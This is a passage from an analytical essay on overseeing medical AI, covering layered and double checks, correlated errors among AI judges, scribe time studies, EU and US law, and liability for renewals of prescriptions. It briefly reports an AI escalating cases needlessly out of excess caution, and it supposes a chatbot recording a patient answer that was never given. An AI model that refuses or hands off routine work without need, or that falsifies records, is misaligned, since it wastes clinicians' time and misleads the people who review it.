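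Radiotherapy provides some of the best evidence that partial checks can add up. In their 2012 study *Quality control quantification (QCQ)*, Ford, Terezakis and colleagues examined incidents that staff at two academic clinics had reported, none of which harmed a patient. They worked out which of 15 common checks could have detected each of the 292 potentially most serious incidents and 30 milder ones. A physicist's review of the treatment plan could have detected 63 per cent, and no other single check could have detected more than half. Seven checks together could have detected 97 per cent, and none of the other checks could have detected the rest.

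That 97 per cent is what the checks could have caught if they had worked well. In another analysis of incident reports, cited by *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores*, physics review detected only 38 per cent of the errors that passed through it. Ford and colleagues also studied only incidents that somebody had noticed and reported, so errors that escape everyone are probably under-represented. The study is still encouraging for layered oversight, but the choice of checks clearly matters, since one widely used test of radiotherapy equipment and plans before treatment added little to the rest.

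A clinic can't judge its checks just by adding another and seeing what errors it finds. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* describes a clinic where a second physics review found no errors. The first review may have caught every error, or both reviews may have missed the same ones.

### What a second nurse adds

Hospitals have decades of experience with combining checks. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it, a practice that began in the United States in the 1960s, when hospitals borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes this history. Johanna Westbrook, who studies medication safety in Australia, wants hospitals to stop routinely requiring double checks.

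Older research found that double checking had a small benefit. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double checks and 2.98 with single ones. The researchers doubted that the difference mattered clinically. A systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), identified three good-quality studies. Only one showed a significant association between double checking and fewer errors, according to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). ISMP replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that the review mainly shows a shortage of good research. That is fair, but it leaves hospitals with little evidence to support such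 an expensive practice.

In practice, the second check is rarely independent. Westbrook and her colleagues watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required an independent double check for nearly 70 per cent of these doses, but the nurses carried one out only 1 per cent of the time. In 93 per cent of checks they shared information, such as which drug to expect. The researchers found no link between these checks and fewer or milder errors. A physician who reads an AI's conclusion before the patient's record is in much the same position as the second nurse.

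Truly independent checks do better. Westbrook's team later ran a randomised simulation in which 82 nurses checked for planted errors. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3 per cent of the errors, and pairs checking independently caught 77.7 per cent. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, the formula predicts that pairs would have caught about 89 per cent, so the second nurse helped only about half as much as predicted. Almost all of the improvement was among experienced nurses, and those with less than five years' experience did no better in pairs than alone.

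In an earlier simulation, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) compared single and double checks by emergency and critical care nurses. Double checks caught all of the wrong vials, while single checks caught 54 per cent. For dosing errors, double checks caught 33 per cent and single checks 9 per cent, according to ISMP. This is a large improvement, but two-thirds of the double checks still missed the wrong dose.

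Physicians can also benefit from a second opinion. The French CHARMED trial tested systematic cross-checking between doctors in emergency departments, where one doctor often manages a patient alone. ACEP Now's *Cross-Checking Between Emergency Physicians Reduces Adverse Events* reports that cross-checking reduced medical errors. 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* adds that most of the reduction was in near misses, so the trial is weaker evidence of less harm to patients than of fewer errors.

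Westbrook cites a US children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines. Errors, deaths and lengths of stay did not rise over 40 months and 4,417 children. However, serious medication errors are rare enough that a small increase could have gone unnoticed, and the unit had no randomised comparison. Halligan (2025) describes a five-year British research programme, begun in January 2025, that includes a trial of whether hospitals can reduce double checks and save money without harming more patients.

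### Relying on the next check

Double checks probably disappoint partly because of social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when sharing a task. Westbrook reports that in the simulation, each nurse was 10 per cent less likely to detect planted errors when working in a pair than when checking alone. The pairs together still caught more errors than nurses checking alone.

Loafing on that scale doesn't fully explain why the pairs missed as many errors as they did. If both nurses had become a tenth less likely to spot each error, but their misses were otherwise unrelated, they would still have caught about 84 per cent. Presumably some of the planted errors were hard for everyone to spot, so both nurses tended to miss them.

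People may also skip parts of a check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids safely, staff completed a median of only one of the seven double-check items. Zhao and colleagues report that in observational studies, nurses performed required double checks for anywhere from about half to nearly all doses. Reasons for skipping checks include interruptions, time pressure and the lack of a free colleague.

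With AI renewals, a pharmacist may assume that the software has already looked for interactions, and the company may loosen the software's escalation rules because a pharmacist will see the order anyway. In the invented example, if all three layers lost a tenth of their catch rates, the share of wrong renewals would rise from 0.56 to 0.66 per cent. Each layer would have to lose nearly a quarter of its catch rate before the single reviewer with a 60 per cent catch rate did better. Relaxing the checks in this way therefore does some harm, but much less than the shared list does in this example.

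### When one AI checks another

A model from a different company can make the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

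Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judge which of two answers is better. They used the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) to estimate how many independent judges a group is worth, where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the three were worth only about 1.4 independent judges.

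The tasks were not medical, and the formula measures how much independent evidence the judges provide, not how accurate they are. In one test, the three leading models got 93.3 per cent of the answers right by majority vote. A larger group that mixed strong and weaker models got 91.5 per cent, although it provided nearly as much evidence as four independent judges. A clinic therefore shouldn't choose a worse monitor just because it is different. It would do better to give a good monitor information that the first AI didn't have, such as the patient's latest blood tests.

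### Errors the existing checks were not built for

Medicine's safeguards developed around human errors, which mostly vary from one clinician to another. A model can repeat the same error across thousands of patients, yet each person who sees it can take it for an isolated mistake. Suppose a chatbot makes the same error in 1 per cent of 10,000 prescription renewals, spread at random over 500 pharmacies. About 410 pharmacies will see no faulty renewal, 80 will see one, and only nine will see more than one. Even if every pharmacist spots the error, few will have any reason to suspect a pattern, so somebody has to collect their reports in one place.

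A false record can defeat several checks at once. Suppose the chatbot never asks the woman with the sore knee about painkillers, but writes "takes no ibuprofen" in its summary. The pharmacist and the auditor then have a reason to stop looking, and the next renewal may repeat the statement. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *LAAF* that a language model always returns something, even where a database would find no matching record and return nothing. The model's wording doesn't reliably show whether a statement has any support.

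One way to detect such statements is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. This can reveal uncertainty in the model's output, but Chaturvedi and colleagues note that it can't catch an error the model makes confidently every time. Comparing the answer with a trusted source works better if the source contains the right information. Software could require every statement about the patient in the chatbot's summary to link to the message in which she said it. A pharmacist could then see within a minute that nobody had asked about ibuprofen.

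Omissions are harder to notice than false statements, because nothing on the page looks wrong. Specific prompts can help people notice them. In a simulation listed by ISMP, nurses caught 80 per cent of wrong-patient errors when their checklist told them to verify the patient's identity, and 15 per cent when it did not. The display of missing facts that the Costa Rican researchers proposed could help pharmacists for the same reason. Someone has to think of each prompt beforehand, so reviewers should also read some full transcripts and ask what is missing.

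Average figures can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients use the chatbot in a second language and often misunderstand its questions. The AI gets 10 per cent of their renewals wrong, and the layers catch only a fifth of those errors because every layer relies on the patients' answers. For everyone else, the figures are the same as in the original example.

| | Patients | AI errors | Errors that reach patients | Share of patients affected |
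|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-language users | 500 | 50 | 40 | 8% |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 190 | 53 | 0.56% |
| All patients | 10,000 | 240 | 93 | 0.93% |

The overall rate still looks acceptable, but second-language users are about fourteen times as likely to receive a wrong renewal. A random audit of 200 charts would include about ten from this group, and on average fewer than one of those ten would contain an error. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue, in a Lancet essay summarised by Pakenham-Walsh, that a single, supposedly neutral reviewer is badly placed to detect harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. They did not measure this, but the arithmetic supports their argument. An audit that checked age and language separately could miss a problem confined to older second-language users. Auditors would need to read extra charts from small groups and ask some of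 those patients what they had understood.

### Correcting a fault everywhere at once

The usual reply is that a uniform fault is easier to deal with than thousands of individual ones, since one correction protects every later patient. The company can also contact patients who have already had renewals. If the chatbot never asked about over-the-counter painkillers, the company's records won't show which patients take ibuprofen, but it can ask everyone on lisinopril. This would be much harder for a clinic whose physicians forgot to ask, because each physician would have missed different patients.

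This is an advantage when the fault lies in a list of questions, a dose limit or a threshold, but it is less reliable when the fault lies in the language model. Chaturvedi and colleagues argue that a model's errors arise from its training as a whole, so developers can't locate and patch them like an ordinary software bug. A company might instruct its model never to record an answer the patient didn't give, and find that it still occasionally does. The company could then use ordinary software to block any summary that contains such a statement.

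Somebody also has to find the fault before the company can correct it, and checks that rely on the same information as the AI may never reveal it. A faulty correction would reach every patient as quickly as a good one, so the company should test it on a small share of renewals before applying it to all of them.

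## How much time each form of oversight saves

An AI that spares a physician five minutes per case is of little use if overseeing it takes four. The average number of clinician minutes that each case still needs is:

(1 − *q*) × *r* × *t* + *q* × *u* + *d*

Here *q* is the share of cases the AI escalates, and *r* is the share of the remaining cases that a clinician reviews. Each review takes *t* minutes and each escalated case takes *u* minutes. The last term, *d*, is the extra work per case that comes up later, such as answering a pharmacist's call about a puzzling order.

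### A renewal service in minutes

Suppose a physician working alone takes five minutes to handle a renewal request. The AI escalates 28 per cent of requests, as in the Utah pilot. An escalated request takes six minutes, because the physician also has to read what the AI has done. All the figures except the 28 per cent are invented.

| Arrangement | *q* | *r* | *t* | *d* | Minutes per request | Time saved |
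|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-performance of every case | 0% | 100% | 5 | 0 | 5.00 | None |
| Sign-off on every case | 28% | 100% | 1.5 | 0 | 2.76 | 45% |
| 10 per cent sample | 28% | 10% | 4 | 0.3 | 2.27 | 55% |
| 10 per cent sample, half the escalations | 14% | 10% | 4 | 0.3 | 1.48 | 70% |

A sampled review takes longer than a sign-off because the physician reads the whole transcript and opens the patient's record. The 0.3 minutes of later work per request would cover three ten-minute calls for every hundred requests.

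Moving from sign-off to sampling saves only half a minute per request. Escalated cases take up 1.68 of the 2.27 minutes under sampling, so halving the number of escalated cases would save more than that. Reading 5 per cent of the other cases instead of 10 would save about nine seconds.

A needless escalation takes as long as four sign-offs. If the more cautious AI escalated 40 per cent of requests, oversight by sampling would take 2.94 minutes per request, which is longer than signing off on everything from the less cautious AI. The two arrangements take the same time when the more cautious AI escalates about 37 per cent of requests.

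But a clinic can't halve its escalations by removing only the overly cautious ones, which Utah's physicians put at 31 per cent of the total. That would bring the rate down to about 19 per cent and the time to 1.78 minutes. To get to 14 per cent, the AI would also have to act alone in about a quarter of the cases that physicians thought it was right to hand over.

The savings also depend on how carefully physicians worked before. If they used to clear renewals from a queue in two minutes each, sign-off and the 10 per cent sample would both take longer than the old routine, unless escalated cases became quicker too. The extra time might make renewals safer for patients. If the physician opened the laboratory results during sign-off and took three minutes instead of one and a half, the saving would fall from 45 to 23 per cent.

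### Trials of AI scribes

Researchers have measured how long sign-off takes with ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft a note that the clinician must check before signing. The results are only a rough guide to renewals, because scribes don't choose treatments and a clinician who was in the room can check the note against memory, which a physician signing off a renewal usually can't do.

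*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles. Physicians given the scribe Nabla spent 9.5 per cent less time on notes than those without a scribe, while those given Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no significant change. The physicians used the scribes in only about 30 per cent of visits, so the averages include many notes that they wrote themselves. If the whole effect came from visits in which they used Nabla, those notes took about a third less time, although physicians may have chosen visits that suited it. Users of both products reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", so they couldn't safely skip reading the notes.

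In a trial in Wisconsin, 66 clinicians got access to an AI scribe at randomly assigned times and typically used it for 71 per cent of their notes. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, report that it saved about 20 minutes on notes per eight-hour day after they removed extreme values. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) reports a 30-minute reduction in after-hours work, but without the extreme values the reduction was about 11 minutes and no longer statistically significant.

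*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, a larger, non-randomised study by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centres. Clinicians who adopted a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time, but their total time in the electronic record fell by only 13.4 minutes. The researchers suggest that some of the time saved went to other work, such as checking notes for accuracy or answering messages, but they did not measure this. The gap between the two figures could also be due to chance.

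Studies without a comparison group can overstate how much time scribes save. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes one study of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users cut their note time from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit. Colleagues without scribes went from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes over the same period, so the scribes may have saved only 0.2 minutes per visit. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* pooled 17 studies that counted the time for review and editing, and found a clear saving overall. But the results varied widely, and their pattern suggests that small studies with disappointing findings may be missing.

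Scribes may still be worth having, because burnout fell by 20 per cent in the Wisconsin trial. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author on the five-centre study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* that the modest time savings are unlikely to explain such improvements fully. Another reason may be that clinicians prefer looking at the patient to typing.

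### Less writing, more reading

A draft saves writing time but adds time for reading and correcting. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* measured reading and writing times separately at a Dutch hospital. The figures below are medians, so the parts don't add up to the totals.

| How the clinician replied | Reading before starting | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
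| From a draft, keeping more than 10 per cent | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |
| From a draft, keeping less than 10 per cent | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |

Clinicians who used the AI's draft spent 14 fewer seconds writing but 19 more reading, and the total time was not significantly different. When they discarded most of the draft, the time spent reading it was wasted. Clinicians also chose when to use a draft, so they may have used drafts for harder messages.

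Other hospitals have found small savings or none. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports on a Stanford pilot in which clinicians used about 20 per cent of the drafts and spent as long on their messages as before. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a study of more than 55,000 messages in which use was similar but the drafts improved response times by 7 per cent. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts that gain at about 20 seconds and adds that reviewing and editing might offset it.

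Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) warns that editing an AI draft may take longer than writing the reply. The researchers compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies and estimated that the best models would reduce the editing workload by 25 to 26 per cent, according to JUCM. The warning therefore applies mainly to poor drafts. Timothy Burdick, a physician on the team, told Today's Hospitalist (*Writing patient messages with AI*) that a clinician who has to change three-quarters of a message may be better off starting from scratch.

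Studies of clinical documents differ on whether editing an AI draft saves time. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* reports that in an orthopaedic office, editing an AI note took 55 seconds, while writing a note from scratch took 81. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a small randomised trial in Kyoto in which 17 eye doctors wrote documents for simulated patients. Those who edited AI drafts finished discharge summaries about a minute sooner, though this difference could be due to chance, and took longer over referral letters.

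Results from emergency departments are also mixed. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* associates scribes with 73 fewer seconds of documentation per patient. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* compared notes written by the same clinicians with and without AI and found no significant difference in editing time (medians of 19.2 and 18.4 minutes). Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per AI note, so they presumably used the time they saved on typing to read and correct the notes.

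### Whether full review can leave a full saving

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that an organisation can't have both the full productivity of general-purpose AI and meaningful human review of everything it produces. To find an error in an AI's analysis, they write, a reviewer must either already know the right answer, in which case the AI wasn't needed, or work it out independently, which repeats the work the AI was meant to save.

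Relins and Birks make an exception for narrow tools that produce a single score or category and have a known error rate. The reviewer's job differs from the tool's, because the reviewer checks whether the result makes sense given facts the tool lacks. They would count a renewal chatbot as general-purpose if any step relies on a large language model, even though the chatbot looks narrow.

The first half of their dilemma is too strong, because a draft can save time even when the reviewer already knows the answer. A physician may know what a note should say and still need several minutes to type it. In the scribe trials, AI drafts did save time overall, but much less than they saved on the writing itself.

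Some tasks are also much quicker to check than to do. Suppose an AI searches 400 pages of old records for any sign that the woman on lisinopril once had a swollen face on a similar drug. A physician might need twenty minutes to do the same. If the AI finds an entry from 2014 and links to the page, the physician can confirm it in thirty seconds. But if the AI reports no such entry, the physician has to read the 400 pages to confirm that.

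So the argument holds for omissions but not for claims that come with evidence. A clinic could have a physician check every positive finding, which takes little time, and test a sample of the negative ones.

Results from medicine mostly fit this. Reviewing a case from Google's AMIE took about 60 per cent as long as a full consultation, so checking a diagnostic interview was only somewhat quicker than conducting one. The MASAI trial cut radiologists' readings by 44 per cent, mainly because most images got one reader instead of two. Relins and Birks are right that large savings usually require people to check less. They want police forces to stop deploying general-purpose AI until better evidence exists. A renewal service could instead choose openly which cases go without review and measure the errors in them.

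### Work that other people take on

Clinicians can save time because someone else does the checking. I.M. Matters (2025) describes a programme in Massachusetts in which AI drafted the notes and a remote human scribe reviewed them, finalised them and entered them into the record. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mass General Brigham’s hybrid ambient approach pays off* reports that the clinicians' after-hours time in the record fell by 41 per cent, but this figure leaves out the scribes' hours. In Wisconsin, AI took over typing that remote human scribes had been doing for clinicians. As the health system expanded its AI scribe, the number of clinicians with a remote human scribe fell from 250 to 35, and annual costs fell by millions of dollars.

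In *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) argue that AI scribes can also create work for people who were not at the consultation. If a draft turns "we might try a scan" into a planned scan, a booking clerk or another doctor may have to find out what the physician meant. They have not measured how often this happens. Clinicians may also end up checking drafts later in the day, when they remember less. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a study of 99 clinicians whose documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient, while the time they spent in the record after hours rose.

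AI renewals could shift much of the work to pharmacists. In the earlier example, a pharmacy spent an extra minute and a half on each AI renewal, including calls. The AI renews 72 per cent of requests, so the average is 1.08 extra minutes per request. Adding this to the time for the 10 per cent sample brings the total to 3.35 minutes and cuts the saving from 55 to 33 per cent. If pharmacists treat signed-off renewals like any others, sign-off then takes less staff time overall than the 10 per cent sample. The loss is smaller in money, because a pharmacist's time usually costs less than a physician's.

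AI screening can either reduce or increase specialists' work. In the eye-screening example, the AI referred 168 of 1,000 adults with diabetes. If 64 per cent of those referred attended, as in the ACCESS trial, specialists would see about 108 people. If the clinic instead told all 1,000 to get an examination and 22 per cent went, specialists would see 220. But if the AI could not read 30 per cent of the photographs, it would refer 420 people, and specialists would see about 270. These rates come from different groups of patients, so the comparison is only a rough illustration.

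The formula also leaves out work that doesn't depend on the number of cases. Suppose a clinic spends 200 staff hours writing the pathway, connecting the software and training people, and then ten hours a month on meetings, updates and analysis of the audits. With 400 requests a month, the 10 per cent sample saves about 18 hours a month, but the fixed work takes ten of them, so the clinic would need about two years to recover the set-up time. A service with 10,000 requests a month would recover it within two weeks if its fixed work did not grow. A small clinic might therefore do better to share a pathway and an audit team with others.

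An easier service may also attract more requests. If requests rose by 30 per cent, the clinic's total saving under the 10 per cent sample would fall from 55 to 41 per cent. Some services have no earlier workload to reduce. Most conversations with Grow Therapy's AI coach, for example, probably replaced no clinician's work. If clinicians had spent three minutes reading each of the more than 350,000 conversations, they would have needed about 17,600 hours over ten months, the work of roughly twelve full-time staff. Scult and colleagues also cite vigilance research in which even motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. A company running such a service can't expect to save clinicians' time, so it has to ask whether the benefit to clients is worth the time reviewers spend.

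### Patients' waiting time

AI-assisted notes may help patients even when they save staff no time. In the emergency study that found no saving in editing time, clinicians still finished the notes 3.4 hours earlier for patients who stayed in hospital and 6.0 hours earlier for those who went home, because they started on them sooner. The next doctor can use a note that is ready that evening.

The difference could be much larger for renewals. Sign-off takes a physician 90 seconds, but if the physician clears the queue once a day, a patient may wait until the next morning. Under sampling, the AI sends 72 per cent of orders within minutes. The two arrangements differ by half a minute of physician time, but by most of a day in how long many patients wait. For someone who has run out of blood-pressure tablets, or has no regular doctor to ask, the shorter wait may be the main benefit of letting the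 AI act alone.

Clinicians can also use the time they save for more appointments, though so far they have added few. In the five-centre study, clinicians who adopted scribes delivered about half a visit more per week, so a practice with 20 clinicians would gain about ten visits a week.

Average waiting times can mislead because the AI escalates the patients who most need a clinician. Suppose every patient used to wait 24 hours for a prescription renewal. The AI now renews 72 per cent of requests almost at once, and the clinic, expecting less work, gives its physician fewer hours to review the rest. If escalated patients then wait 72 hours, the average wait falls to about 20 hours, but patients with possible side effects or abnormal blood tests wait three times as long as before.

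## Who answers for an action no clinician reviewed

Patients get their medication soonest when the AI renews prescriptions without a clinician's review. But if a renewal injures someone, no clinician has made the decision that a court would normally examine. Most rules on medical AI assume some clinician involvement but don't specify what the clinician must do.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI, a category likely to include most diagnostic and triage tools, to design their systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Oversight measures must suit the risk, the setting and how independently the AI acts.

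A physician could have all of these abilities without reviewing each case, by watching a dashboard of completed renewals with the power to cancel any of them or shut the service down. The Act demands more in one situation, when a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. Users then generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Legislators therefore knew how to require a check of every output, but they did not include that requirement in the general rule.

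A regulator could still argue that some medical actions need prior approval, because oversight has to match the risk. Being able to reverse an AI's output helps little if the patient has already swallowed the tablet.

Hospitals have duties too. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act* that hospitals must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. Hospitals must also monitor the system and keep its logs, and breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. In an EU study that Dennstädt and colleagues cite, only 26 per cent of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready.

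The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, which should include most medical devices.

### Decision support and devices in the United States

American law distinguishes software that advises a clinician from software that acts. Since 2016, it has exempted some decision-support software from the FDA's device rules. To qualify, the software must give its recommendations to a health professional and let that professional independently review the basis for them, so that the professional doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. It also can't analyse medical signals or images, such as mammograms and retinal photographs.

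An AI that recommends a ninety-day lisinopril renewal to a physician and shows the blood-pressure readings, kidney results and guideline behind its advice might well qualify for the exemption. If the same AI sends the order directly to the pharmacy, the exemption can't cover it, because no professional receives a recommendation.

The test for the exemption is whether a clinician could check the software's reasoning, even if no one does. A physician who approves two hundred renewals in ten minutes doesn't change the software's legal status, so the exemption isn't evidence that a clinic's reviewers are catching errors.

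A renewal chatbot that falls outside the exemption isn't automatically a medical device either. The FDA declined to comment on Doctronic's pilot and said the issue was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, thought the agency might defer to the state or step in later. Zach Boyd of Utah's AI office said the state would handle its own side and leave the FDA to decide its position. As a result, an app that adjusts insulin within a physician's plan needed federal clearance, while a chatbot that renews about 190 drugs works under a contract with one state.

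Prescribing is mainly a matter for the states. Federal law lets pharmacies dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a licensed practitioner, and each state decides who can hold a licence. Utah allowed the chatbot by promising not to enforce certain licensing rules, and a Doctronic physician is still listed as the prescriber. James Hennessy, a health-care lawyer at Reed Smith, says in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) that licensed professionals must still provide professional medical services. He wonders how state medical boards will deal with AI agents.

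The federal government may take over some of these rules from the states. On November 13, 2026, the agency that runs Medicare published a nonbinding roadmap that envisions one national standard for clinical AI in place of separate state rules. The agency also plans a "competency-based" FDA route that might override conflicting state requirements, according to National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* (2026). It would judge AI by whether it is "better than today", which is a sensible comparison but leaves open how regulators would measure the performance of either the AI or current care.

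### When an insurer says no

Some states already require human review of one kind of AI decision, an insurer's refusal to pay for care. Arizona's HB 2175 took effect in July 2026. It requires a medical director to review each denial for lack of medical necessity individually before the health plan issues it, using independent judgement and not relying solely on someone else's recommendation (Knight, *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*). This is closer to repeating the AI's work than to signing off on it. Texas's SB 815 adds a check on the whole system by letting the state's insurance department audit how health plans use AI to decide whether care is necessary (Texas Medical Association, *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*).

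Arizona's rule covers denials but not approvals. That makes sense for insurers, who save money when they refuse care and mostly lose only money when they approve too much. It would be a poor model for prescribing, because a wrong renewal can put someone in hospital. A renewal service that had clinicians confirm only the AI's refusals would leave its riskier decisions, the approvals, unreviewed.

### One injury, several defendants

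Suppose the AI renews lisinopril for the woman with the sore knee, who keeps taking ibuprofen. Two months later she gets a stomach bug, becomes dehydrated and goes to hospital with kidney failure. To win a negligence case, she would generally have to show that someone owed her a duty of care, that they failed to meet a reasonable standard of care and that this failure caused her injury. Hennessy says there is still too little case law to know how courts will handle AI agents, so this section outlines the likely arguments.

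Her strongest claim may be against the developer. If the chatbot asked only about "other medicines", she could argue that a reasonable company would have asked about supermarket painkillers by name, since the danger is well known. If it did ask about them and she said no, the claim is much weaker. Much depends on the transcript and on which version of the software she used. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) argues that English courts may draw conclusions against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information it controlled. A company should not benefit from being unable to show what its chatbot asked.

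Knight describes the same weakness at insurers. Most can produce a log entry showing that somebody looked at a case, but far fewer can show the data, rules and recommendation as they stood at that moment. Her article comes from a company that serves health plans and has an interest in better records, but the problem is real. For this renewal, the useful evidence would be the exact questions and answers, the pharmacy record the software retrieved and the rules in force at the time.

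The supervising physician never saw the patient's case, so the patient would have to challenge the supervision, for instance by showing that the physician had approved a bad protocol or ignored earlier reports about painkillers. An English court would first ask whether the physician followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts. A defendant would surely repeat the Utah AI office's point that hurried approvals are common. But that would not be a complete defence because, as Berz explains, English courts have been able since a 1997 ruling to reject an accepted practice that has no logical basis.

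Her usual clinic may not know about the renewal, which would give it a good defense. If the clinic had deployed the chatbot, she could argue that it chose an unsuitable tool or left too few staff to handle escalated cases. Employers normally answer for their employees' negligence, but Berz points out that this doctrine fits AI badly. A clinic doesn't train or discipline software as it would a nurse, and a distant company controls how the software works.

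The pharmacist filled an order that looked routine, and the pharmacy's software raised no alert. The patient's best argument would be that the pharmacist should have offered to discuss her medicines. That argument is stronger in states that require the offer.

All of these claims face a problem with causation, because the patient has to show that proper care would probably have prevented her injury. The argument that a physician should have signed off on the renewal is weak, because the physician would have seen no ibuprofen in the transcript or the record and would probably have approved it. She has a better argument that she should have been asked whether she took drugs such as ibuprofen, since she would have answered truthfully and the rules would then have stopped the renewal.

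### Blame without control

Courts and licensing boards look for a person who made the decision, and in an automated service the easiest person to find is the physician whose name is on the order. If that physician merely clicked through a queue, or never saw the case, the blame falls on someone who had little power to prevent the harm. The British pharmacists raised the same worry when they warned about "liability sinks". Blaming the named physician may also lead companies to prefer a cheap reviewer who absorbs liability over an expensive one who finds errors.

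Moving liability towards the people who control the system would reduce this incentive. Berz wants those who design, approve and endorse an AI to share the burden of justifying its use. She argues that a doctor has a duty to rely on an AI only when an institution has validated it and the doctor can make an informed judgement. Better average accuracy isn't enough to create that duty, partly because it can hide systematic harm to a minority of patients. The doctor would still be legally accountable for care at the bedside.

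The AMA goes further in protecting its members. On November 9, 2026, its delegates voted to seek laws that shield physicians who decline to use an AI tool or reject its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The policy would also make the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable when a defective product harms a patient.

The second half matches liability to control fairly well. The first half could lead nervous physicians to reject more renewals that are sound, if rejecting an AI's proposal is legally safe and approving it is not. Those rejections can harm patients too, so protection would be fairer if it depended on whether the review was reasonable, for approvals and rejections alike.

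Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that reportedly holds its AI to the same standard of accountability as a physician. The insurance is useful because an injured patient needs someone who can pay. At the reported fee of $4 per renewal, 10,000 renewals bring in $40,000, and compensation for a single serious injury could easily exceed that. An insurer that expects to pay claims also has a reason to examine the company's error rates.

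Insurance pays only once somebody is liable. It doesn't determine whether the company or the physician was at fault, and the AI has no licence that could be revoked. The account in Becker's Hospital Review omits the limits of the cover and whether it includes the physician named on each order. That physician should find out both before agreeing to the arrangement.

### Device, licensee or supervised assistant

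Regulators could hold an AI to account in at least three ways, depending on what they think it resembles.

| Model | Who grants authority | What they would examine | Who would answer for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device approval | FDA | A product and its intended use, mostly before sale | Mainly the manufacturer |
| Clinician-style licence | A licensing body | Competence within a set scope, rechecked over time | The company behind the AI |
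| Nurse-practitioner model | FDA sets the level of supervision; a physician agrees a local protocol where one is needed | The product and how the practice uses it | The manufacturer and, where there is a protocol, the physician |

One advantage of device approval is that it already exists. The FDA can test claims and restrict a product to certain patients, as it did with UpDoc. Approval is less effective at finding out what happens later. Morrell, Shachar and Weiss (2022), in *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence*, cite an estimate that only 0.5 per cent of incidents involving medical devices are reported. The users of an autonomous product are patients, who are less able than physicians to recognise when it has gone wrong. Trials also tend to include a narrower range of patients than a clinic sees. Hennessy adds that an agent that keeps changing could work quite differently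 in July from the version the FDA approved in January.

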